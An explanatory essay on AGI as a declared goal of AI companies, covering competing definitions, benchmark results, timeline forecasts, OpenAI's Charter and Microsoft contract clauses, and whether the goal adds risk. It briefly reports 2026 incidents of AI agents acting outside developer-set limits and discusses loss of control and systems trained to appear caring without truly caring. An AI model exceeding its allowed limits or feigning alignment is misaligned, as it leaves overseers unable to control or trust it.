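# AGI as a declared goal of AI companies: its effect on risk, the timing of regulation, and which timelines are credible

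## What AGI, a declared goal and a timeline are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, unlike software that does one job, such as playing chess or recognising faces. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the phrase to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud; Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularised it among computer scientists. Today the term is most closely associated with the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Several of these companies have made building AGI their stated purpose.

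A declared goal is a public statement by a company of what it intends to build. It differs from a prediction that AI will reach some point by some date, and from a claim that AI is already there, though one company can make all three. OpenAI's 2018 Charter states a goal. The company's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that AI doing AI research will set the pace of progress within a few years. Its president, Greg Brockman, came close to a claim of arrival in September 2026, when he suggested that people may one day date AGI to the new model GPT-6 Astra (quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). The meaning of each statement depends on what "AGI" means, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly called it "a very poorly defined term" days before the model's launch (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

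### Three ways to define AGI

OpenAI defines AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system has to work without a person directing each step. The Charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages. Tying the definition to paid work gives it a measurable standard, but Morris and colleagues note two problems. Some aspects of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. A system may also be able to do a job long before law or custom allows anyone to use it, so the economic evidence arrives later than the capability. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object more broadly that such a definition reduces engineering and social questions to economic metrics.

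Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind define levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. They rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it does that well). They exclude physical tasks, and they rate what a system could do, whether or not it has been deployed. An "Emerging" AGI, level 1, does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" AGI, level 2, reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled" adults are those who have the relevant skill, so for written English the comparison is with people who are literate and fluent in it. The three higher levels, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists in full, require the 90th percentile, then the 99th, then performance above that of every human.

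In 2023 Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1. They also matched other people's definitions of AGI to the levels. Many correspond to level 2, while OpenAI's fits level 4 better. Of two people who both expect "AGI by 2030", one may therefore mean an AI on a par with the median professional and the other an AI that outdoes 99 professionals in 100. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed set of tasks for measuring the levels, so assigning a system to one remains a judgement.

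Other researchers base their definition on a test. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a series of AI benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition is about learning, and knowledge acquired beforehand should not help much. Its current benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system in small turn-based games with no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the aim by acting. The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. It is the median number of actions among those who finished a level.

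*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also relies on tests, but takes them from human psychology. The tests compare an AI system with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, each worth 10%, and a score of 100% signifies AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, and a system that scores zero there can reach at most 90% overall. Hendrycks and colleagues state that they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that a score does not directly predict automation.

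### One system under two definitions

GPT-6 Astra shows how much a system's status as AGI can depend on the definition used. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning efficiency, and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In that set-up, the model could keep its internal reasoning from one request to the next. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down, Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this lower score is the one to compare with the 7.8% of OpenAI's previous model. Astra therefore passes the test if one accepts the more generous set-up.

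Testing the Charter's definition requires evidence about paid work, such as the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, runs with the data company Scale AI. The index consists of 240 real freelance jobs that took people 29 hours on average. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and a job counts only if the AI's version is at least as good (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). In the ranking of 10 November 2026, reproduced in Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), Astra's version was at least as good on 20.8% of the jobs. Astra fell short of the professional on roughly four jobs in five, so it does not meet the Charter's requirement of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

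Both verdicts are weaker than they look. ARC Prize declines to call Astra an AGI because the games, unlike the world, are closed and deterministic, and because it expects a true AGI to solve them in the standard set-up too. It would therefore expect an AGI to get a perfect score, but does not take a perfect score as proof of AGI. The Remote Labor Index contains much design, video and 3D modelling, and Astra does better on other kinds of work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports a score of 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, though only 41.4% on one of automating multi-step workflows. The index also leaves out conversations with clients and projects that run for months. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the jobs in such tests are so self-contained that even high scores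 would not imply the automation of whole professions. A low score is therefore strong evidence against a claim to meet the Charter's definition, while a high score would be only weak evidence for it.

An answer of "no" under this definition also needs a date, because the best score has risen quickly. In the same November ranking, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3%, compared with 2.5% for the best model in October 2025.

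Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar exercise on paper, examining the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a performance-based definition. It could not be settled under the economic one without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Because one person chose and scored all the definitions, the exercise is only an illustration. But it explains why arguments about whether AGI has arrived seldom end, since people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. After Astra's launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived but did not define it. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that such announcements muddy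 the debate and that Astra falls short of conventional definitions.

### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The top rung of the DeepMind ladder comes close to it. Whether AI would reach superintelligence after AGI is an empirical question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that the evidence suggests progress will not stop at the level of the most capable humans. AI already surpasses people at Go and at predicting protein shapes, and capability has so far risen with computing power. The paper concedes that many of the superhuman systems used methods quite unlike human ones, which makes them a weaker guide to general abilities. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests picturing superintelligence as, at minimum, a great many AGIs that each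 surpass the top human expert, run at 100 times human speed and coordinate very well.

The route to superintelligence that worries people most is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, which then do the same. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two milestones for this process. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI so good at AI research that a lab would rather keep it than all its human researchers. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a lab with a SAR is expected to use it to build better AI, with TED-AI or superintelligence following soon after. He adds that the process has no exact start, although there may be a recognisable point at which it is under way in earnest.

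An example with invented numbers shows how much the strength of this feedback matters. Suppose a lab needs five more generations of models to reach some milestone, and the first takes 12 months. If AI gives no help and every generation takes as long as the first, the milestone is 60 months away. If each generation takes 90% as long as the one before, it is about 49 months away. If each takes half as long, it is about 23 months away. People who look at the same models today can arrive at very different dates because they disagree about how long each generation will take relative to the last, a ratio that nobody can yet measure well. That ratio could also exceed one, if research problems get harder faster than AI gets better at solving them.

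### What a timeline is

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a named milestone. Mowshowitz lists several milestones that people confuse, including when AI gains a given capability, when humans are no longer involved in AI research, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Wording alone can move the answer by decades. Aguilera Briones cites survey results with a median of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and of 2116 for the full automation of labour.

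People usually quote only the median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. This leaves out much of their forecast. For example, two imaginary forecasters, Ines and Olaf, agree on a definition of AGI and, at the start of 2027, give the following probabilities for its arrival.

| Period of arrival | Ines | Olaf |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 5% | 30% |
| 2029–2032 | 45% | 20% |
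| 2033–2040 | 45% | 15% |
| After 2040, or never | 5% | 35% |

Ines and Olaf both have a median at the end of 2032, but the median alone hides how much they disagree. Olaf's probability that AGI arrives within two years is six times Ines's, and his probability that it arrives after 2040 or never is seven times hers. It would therefore be misleading to call him simply the more alarmed of the two. Someone might hold his view if they believed that present methods will either succeed soon or stall.

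Suppose 2028 ends without AGI. Olaf drops the 30% he had placed on the years through 2028 and scales up the rest, which moves his median to the end of 2040. Ines drops only 5%, and her median moves to about the middle of 2033. Neither has changed their mind about how AI works. A forecaster may therefore be consistent even if their median changes a lot from year to year, and a stable median doesn't prove good judgement.

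For policymakers, the early part of the distribution often matters more than the middle, because that is where preparation may come too late. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, but also if it fails when the decisive events come later.

### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Many published timelines are conditional forecasts, which hold only if a stated assumption does. In November 2026 the members of the AI Futures Project gave chances of between 35% and 65% that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. They also all predicted that a SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. Without that condition, the SAR forecast would also be a prediction about what governments and companies will do.

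The overall probability of AGI arriving by a certain date is an average of its probabilities with and without a slowdown, weighted by how likely each case is. Suppose the chance is 50% if nobody slows down and 10% if somebody does, and that a slowdown is 40% likely. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. Both 50% and 34% are correct, but a legislator deciding whether to slow development needs the 50% figure, which is the chance if he and everyone else do nothing. Citing 34% as a reason not to act would be circular, since it is that low partly because it includes the chance that somebody acts.

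### The risks, and the questions that follow

Four kinds of risk come up throughout the debate.

- Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to do harm that they could not otherwise do, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems.
- Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways nobody intended and people can no longer correct or stop them, which some writers take to end in human extinction and others in a gradual loss of influence.
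- Concentration of power is the danger that a company, a government or a small group gains through AI an advantage that nobody else can check.
- Economic disruption is the replacement of paid human work faster than workers and institutions can adapt.

These risks can arise before AGI. OpenAI says that Astra, which does not meet the Charter's definition of AGI on the evidence above, can find unknown software flaws and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that a system that masters chemical engineering before it can reason soundly about ethics may be dangerous even if its overall level is modest.

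Anyone who has to respond to the companies' ambitions faces three questions. Does the declared goal change what they build, and does it make the result more dangerous? How soon might AGI or superintelligence arrive, and how far can the estimates be trusted? When must rules take effect, and what should they apply to? The third question depends on the other two because rules have a lead time, the interval between deciding to make a rule and the day it binds and can be enforced. If the lead time is two years, Ines would say that a rule begun at the start of 2027 has a 5% chance of coming too late for AGI, and Olaf would say 30%. The tolerable chance depends on what the companies are building. Even 30% might be acceptable for a better office assistant, but 5% could already be too much for a system that people may be unable to stop.

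## What the companies say they are building, and what binds them to it

Evidence of a company's goal is most reliable when the company would have to give something up to fake it. Public statements are the weakest evidence, since an executive can stop using a term from one interview to the next. Founding documents, such as charters and certificates of incorporation, are stronger because changes to them leave a record. Contracts are stronger still, because another party has paid for the promise and can sue over it. The strongest evidence is how a company uses its computing power and staff, since it can't use them for anything else at the same time. OpenAI has left the fullest record, which shows that its goal has held steady while most of the promises attached to it have weakened or disappeared.

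### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI's leaders have often played down the term AGI. In March 2025 the company wrote that it no longer expected a single transformative moment and saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. That August, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already dismissed claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* points out that the two companies nevertheless signed a contract in autumn 2025 in which large sums depended on AGI.

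OpenAI was much firmer in court. Elon Musk, one of its founders, had sued it for abandoning its original purpose. In its answer of April 2025, OpenAI (2025) stated that it had had "one mission" since December 2015, to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. A court filing is a more serious statement than a podcast remark, but it is also advocacy, and OpenAI had a strong reason to say its mission had not changed. However, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) describes repeated revisions to the wording, the last of which removed the word "safely".

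OpenAI has kept the goal through these changes. OpenAI (2026) opened its public policy agenda in June with the same sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. Even when it called for limits on superintelligence in November 2026, it described building smarter AI as imperative. These statements are good evidence that OpenAI still wants AGI, but they tell us little about what it would give up to get there safely.

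### The Charter's promise to step aside

The 2018 Charter is more specific. In it, OpenAI commits to trying to build AGI directly, but says it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. Building AGI is therefore a means to the mission. But OpenAI also says it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient.

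The most unusual passage is the assist clause, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if it came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

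This trigger concerns one particular rival's timeline, so it is harder to meet than it looks. Olaf, the imaginary forecaster who gave a 30% chance of AGI in 2027–2028, meant AGI from any developer, so his figure for a single rival would be even lower. If AGI were certain to arrive within two years, and OpenAI and two rivals were equally likely to build it first, each rival would have a one-in-three chance of being first. Neither would meet the trigger if "success" means building AGI first. If it means building AGI at all, both might meet it, and the Charter gives no rule for choosing between them. The promise is weakest in a close race, the danger OpenAI wrote it to address, and clearest when one rival is far ahead.

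OpenAI would also have decided for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close that rival was to AGI. Even so, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the clause as a safeguard, along with a cap on shareholders' returns meant to remove the incentive to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for profit.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, sets out a new list that keeps the mission sentence but omits the assist clause. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This leaves room for a pause, but the list contains no promise to stop competing and no trigger that an outsider could check. Altman promises to be open about when and why the company's principles change, yet he mentions neither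 the Charter nor the missing clause.

Altman's reasoning about races had changed too. In a post on his personal blog that month, quoted by Euronews (2026), he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and he proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. OpenAI had said in 2018 that it might withdraw from a dangerous race, but its answer in 2026 was to spread the technology, which it can do while competing as hard as before. One can argue in defense of the change that a company serving a large share of the world's AI users can't simply hand its work to a rival. But anyone who still cites the assist clause as a restraint on OpenAI is relying on a promise that the company's current principles omit.

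### Whether anyone can enforce the mission

The wording of OpenAI's mission matters legally because of the company's corporate form. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 that subsidiary has been a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the corporation "is required to advance its stated mission" and to consider the interests of everyone it affects.

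*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the versions year by year and shows that in 2024 OpenAI cut its mission statement from several sentences to one, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The new version doesn't mention safety. Lawyers could argue that it still implies a duty of safety, since an unsafe AGI wouldn't benefit humanity, but an implied duty is harder to enforce than a written one.

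Musk's lawsuit might have tested how much OpenAI's mission binds it, since he claimed that the company had breached a charitable trust. The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI, because the question was whether OpenAI had broken a trust, not whether AI was safe. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to reject the claims. Fortune (2026) reports that it did so because Musk had sued after the three-year limit had passed. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had departed from its mission, so the verdict is not evidence either way.

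### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contracts

For almost seven years, the terms of OpenAI's biggest commercial relationship depended on whether it had reached AGI. In July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion "to support us building artificial general intelligence". Microsoft would get licences only to technology that OpenAI made before reaching AGI. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract, which became public at Musk's trial, defines AGI in almost the same words as the Charter. VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI* describes how the decision on whether AGI had been reached lay with OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had six members at the time.

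The clause protected the mission in one respect, since no investor would own rights to the most powerful system. But it also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, to free itself from Microsoft's licence, and gave Microsoft a reason to dispute any declaration. The Charter's loose definition of AGI would have done little to settle such a dispute.

The companies then added a financial test. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* relays a report by The Information that, under a 2023 agreement, a system would count as AGI only if it could also generate the maximum returns owed to early investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the test made an early declaration of AGI much harder. It also moved the contractual meaning of AGI away from what a legislator would care about, since a system could be dangerous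 long before it earned $100 billion, and a very profitable one might be quite narrow.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. Under the terms in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025), an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Confirmation would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, if that had not already lapsed at the end of 2030. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models made after AGI, so the clause no longer served its original purpose of keeping AGI out of an investor's hands. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI on its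 own.

Six months later, the companies removed the remaining consequences too. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, the day after Altman published the new principles, that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The payments now have a total cap, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, concludes that the clause is dead, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) reads the announcement the same way. This is an inference from a summary, since the companies did not publish the amended contract with it, but it is hard to see what else the phrase about technology progress could mean.

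*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at 20% of revenue. Suppose OpenAI earns $100 billion a year in 2029 and 2030, and experts verify AGI at the end of 2028. OpenAI would owe nothing on those two years' revenue under the October 2025 terms, but up to $40 billion under the April 2026 terms, depending on the cap. Declaring AGI could once have saved OpenAI tens of billions of dollars, but it now saves nothing under this contract. OpenAI's claims about AGI are therefore a little more believable, since it no longer has this reason to exaggerate. They also matter less, because no panel has to check them.

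### Where the money goes

OpenAI's spending fits its stated goal. In the October 2025 agreement, it contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* cites reports that the company expects to spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, largely on computing. Altman concedes in the new principles that buying so much computing power on relatively small revenue looks "weird", and says the reason is a belief in a future of universal prosperity.

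Spending on this scale shows that OpenAI is betting on AI that is far more capable, far more widely used, or both. It doesn't show which, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. To distinguish the two, an adviser could ask a company what share of its computing goes to research and training, and what share of its technical staff work on more general models instead of existing products. A company that reported 70% for both would be pursuing more general AI, regardless of how it described its work publicly.

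Anthropic shows why use of the word AGI is a poor test of what a company is trying to build. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that he dislikes the term and prefers "powerful AI". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks, which would satisfy most definitions of AGI. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation is vaguer. It commits the company to developing "advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", without defining "advanced" (Willison, 2026).

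Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for a planned public share sale is stronger evidence, because a company can be liable for misleading investors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the company's warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also lists as a risk its reliance on its own AI to produce future models, because new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate. It is thus telling investors that it expects to approach recursive self-improvement and may not be able to control the pace.

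*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), an opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, counts 42 mentions of the "Company Purpose" in the same filing, which also lists roughly $500 billion in computing commitments that Anthropic cannot cancel. Some run for ten years. Even if all of them were spread evenly over ten years, they would cost about $50 billion a year. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, nearly 14 times the figure a year earlier, so Anthropic may be able to afford them. But it owes the money even if it decides that slowing down would be safer, so these contracts bind it more firmly than its stated purpose does.

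Anthropic's governance is meant to counter that pressure. A single special share will give its seven founders 50.1% of the votes, so outside shareholders can't force them to put profit first. An independent trust can elect a majority of the board. According to the column, nobody knows what would happen if the trustees came to believe the founders had lost their commitment to safety. Whether Anthropic keeps to its purpose depends on a few people and on an arrangement that no serious dispute has tested.

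### Other developers

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, openly declares AGI as a goal. Its post *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) suggested that AGI could arrive within the coming years. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had negotiated for years for a separate legal structure and that Google had ended the talks. Google therefore decides, through its ordinary corporate governance, what happens to any AGI the laboratory builds.

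Mark Zuckerberg's letter *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) promised that Meta would bring superintelligence to everyone, and the company gathered its AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, announced in 2024 that it had "one goal and one product". The lack of any other product is evidence that the company's staff and computing go toward superintelligence.

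Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, said in 2023 that its purpose was to understand the universe. It started as a public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up that status the year before. A company can therefore drop a legal commitment to a public purpose without the public noticing for more than a year.

Two Chinese developers have also declared AGI as a goal. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company was aiming for AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main aim in AI, and within days Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Most of that infrastructure spending would also serve its ordinary cloud customers, so it is weaker evidence of Alibaba's commitment to AGI than its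 size suggests.

The French company Mistral AI is an exception because it trains large general-purpose models without declaring AGI as its goal. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told The New York Times in 2024 that he did not believe in AGI and compared talk of it to talk of creating God. A rule that applied only to companies that declare AGI as their goal would not cover Mistral, and would give the others a reason to reword their goals.

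AGI projects have extended beyond a few famous companies. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) counted 45 projects in 30 countries, including universities and a European programme to simulate the brain. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) counted 72 projects in 37 countries. These historical counts are a poor guide to how many organisations could build AGI now. They include a small academic group and DeepMind as one project each, and very few of the projects could ever have paid for the computing that a frontier model needs.

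| Company | How it words its goal | Date | What is legally or financially tied to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | 2018; repeated 2026 | Duty to advance the mission as a public benefit corporation; Microsoft's AGI clause, from 2019 until apparently April 2026 |
| Anthropic | "Advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit; "powerful AI" | After 2021; 2024 | Purpose in its certificate of incorporation; a trust that can elect most of the board |
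| Google DeepMind | A responsible path to AGI | 2025 | No separate legal structure; Google controls it |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence for everyone | 2025 | A dedicated division, but no special legal duty |
| xAI | Understand the universe | 2023 | Public benefit status, given up in 2024 |
| Safe Superintelligence | One product, a safe superintelligence | 2024 | The whole business, as announced |
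| DeepSeek | AGI as its destination | 2024 | No public legal commitment |
| Alibaba | AGI as its main aim in AI | 2025 | A spending plan of at least 380 billion yuan, shared with its cloud business |
| Mistral AI | Does not declare AGI as a goal | 2024 | Not applicable |

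## Testing whether the goal itself raises risk

A company that wants to build AGI usually also has a lot of money, huge numbers of specialised chips and customers who want more capable AI. Any of these could make its products more dangerous. Finding out what the goal adds requires comparing the company with one that has the same money, chips and customers but isn't trying to build AGI. Any danger the two share would exist without the goal, so the goal's effect is the difference in danger between them.

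Imagine two labs with equal resources. Alder has declared AGI as its goal, while Birch only wants to sell software. Suppose Alder builds more independent systems, which without safeguards would have an 8% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, compared with 4% for Birch's. Alder also takes the danger more seriously, so its safeguards prevent half of these accidents, while Birch's prevent a quarter. Alder's risk is then 4% and Birch's is 3%, so the goal adds one percentage point once both the systems and the safeguards are counted. If Alder gave up its goal and became like Birch, three-quarters of its risk would remain.

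Wanting AGI and declaring it as a goal may have different effects. A third hypothetical lab, Cedar, wants AGI as much as Alder does but doesn't say so. Comparing Alder with Birch shows the combined effect of the goal and its declaration, while comparing Alder with Cedar isolates the effect of the declaration.

Comparing Alder with an equally rich Birch also leaves out the money that a goal can bring in, as it did when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI. The test is therefore better at showing what the goal changes in companies that already have their resources than at showing how they got them.

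### How the goal could add danger

Anthony Aguirre argues that aiming at AGI leads companies to build a particularly dangerous kind of system. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. In *Keep the Future Human*, he reads A-G-I as autonomy (the ability to act without supervision), generality (the range of tasks a system can take on) and intelligence (how well it does them). Many AI systems have one or two of these properties. A Go program plays brilliantly and chooses its own moves, but it can only play Go. An ordinary chatbot can discuss almost anything, but it acts only when instructed.

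Replacing a worker takes all three. If one is missing, the employer still needs a person to supervise the system, do the tasks it can't do or correct its mistakes. Aguirre thinks this is why companies want AGI in particular. Wages make up a large share of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year, and he expects businesses to pay far more for a substitute for an employee than for a tool that makes the employee faster. He points out that the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter describes such a substitute.

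Autonomy, generality and high intelligence let a system replace workers, but they also make it hard to control. The more autonomy it has, the fewer of its actions a person sees in time to stop them. No one can list everything a general system might do, whereas a chess program only plays chess. A highly intelligent system is also hard to predict, since anyone who could foresee every move of a stronger chess program could beat it. Aguirre adds that developers can train a system to behave as though it cares what people want, but cannot guarantee that it actually cares.

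He proposes "Tool AI" instead, meaning systems that can be very capable but lack the full combination of properties. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, and his co-authors made a more specific proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own and would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Scientists could use it to speed up research. Developers could use it to estimate the chance that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm, and to block the action if the chance was too high.

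If such systems could deliver most of what people want from AI, companies that built autonomous ones instead would be making a choice, which the goal of AGI might explain. But nobody has shown that a Scientist AI could match autonomous systems commercially. It might also not stay passive, because a user could make it part of an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some aim and carrying out the answer.

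Blili-Hamelin and colleagues focus more on how pursuing AGI affects research than on what AGI itself would do. They describe six traps that already exist in AI research and argue that talk of AGI makes them worse.

- The illusion of consensus arises when people use the same word for different aims and assume they agree. Two laboratories may both say they are working towards AGI without sharing a definition or a research plan, and nobody then debates which aim is better.
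- "Supercharging bad science" is what happens when researchers test vague ideas. If nobody has defined a term precisely, no experiment can refute a claim about it. One paper credited a model with "imagination" because it could link particular objects to a wider visual context, which may have little to do with imagination in people.
- Presuming value-neutrality means treating a political or ethical choice as a technical one. A definition of intelligence implies a view about which abilities are worth having, even if it consists entirely of mathematics.
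- In a goal lottery, a goal wins because of luck or incentives instead of merit. Researchers chase top scores on popular benchmarks because these bring money and reputation, even where the scores say little about how a system performs in use.
- Generality debt builds up when developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They still have to make those decisions later, when it takes more work.
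- Normalised exclusion leaves the choice of goals to a small group. People whom the technology will affect have little say, and neither do experts in the fields that AGI would supposedly master. Universities can't afford the computing power to pursue other goals at a similar scale.

Generality debt has the clearest link to safety. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but a system meant to do anything anywhere has no specific conditions to test. Birch would have the same problem if it sold a general-purpose chatbot, though, whatever it thought about AGI. The other traps mostly lead to wasted effort and unfair decisions, although bad science could also hide a danger. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give good reasons to distrust the goal, but they rely on examples and don't compare laboratories that pursue AGI with those that don't, so they don't show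 how much harm the goal adds.

They also concede that a more careful account of AGI might avoid some of the traps. But they want researchers to pursue many specific aims, and they reply that people value AGI largely because it gives the field one grand aim.

### Why a lab without the goal might do the same

Aguirre's account of what companies hope to earn also gives a reason to doubt that the goal matters. If replacing workers is worth trillions of dollars, Birch will want to do it too. Companies with different origins have converged on the same kind of product. Aguirre observes that Meta and Microsoft now follow paths "substantially similar" to those of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, all of which he says were founded to build AGI.

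Demand from ordinary customers also pushes companies toward more autonomous AI. Aguirre notes that an assistant that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish a 20-step task only about half the time. A customer who wants the task done nine times out of ten needs a system that gets each step right about 99.5% of the time. Any company that sells such assistants will therefore work to make them more competent over longer stretches without help. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set. These incidents bear out the worry about autonomy, but they don't show that the goal of building AGI was to blame, since companies would build agents for their customers anyway.

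The goal of building AGI may have been decisive in 2015, even if it makes little difference to what most companies sell today. DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build AGI years before general-purpose AI had a large market, when a company interested only in profit had little reason to try. Without them, the technology might have arrived later. After ChatGPT showed how many people would use such a system, other companies could copy the approach without believing in AGI.

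Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether reaching AGI would be especially important. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products, and the slow process of organisations learning to use them. A hospital that gets access to a better model still has to test it, train its staff, satisfy regulators and work out who is liable for mistakes. In a companion essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that no level of capability would have sudden effects on the economy or on safety. They think danger depends less on what a system can do than on how much power people give it. If they are right, a company that declares AGI as its goal would change little just by reaching it.

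This argument works well for hospitals, banks and government offices, but less well for the labs themselves. A lab can start using a new model in its own research the day training ends, without having to persuade a customer or, often, satisfy a regulator. If AI has sudden effects anywhere, they are most likely to occur in the labs.

Two further arguments suggest that the goal could reduce risk. First, expecting to build AGI gives a company a reason to prepare for losing control of it, which a company that considers AGI a fantasy doesn't have. Second, declaring the goal warns others. Legislators can question Alder about its plans and ask what would make it stop, but they may not learn of Cedar's plans until it has carried them out. This second argument supports only the declaration, since announcing a dangerous goal doesn't justify pursuing it.

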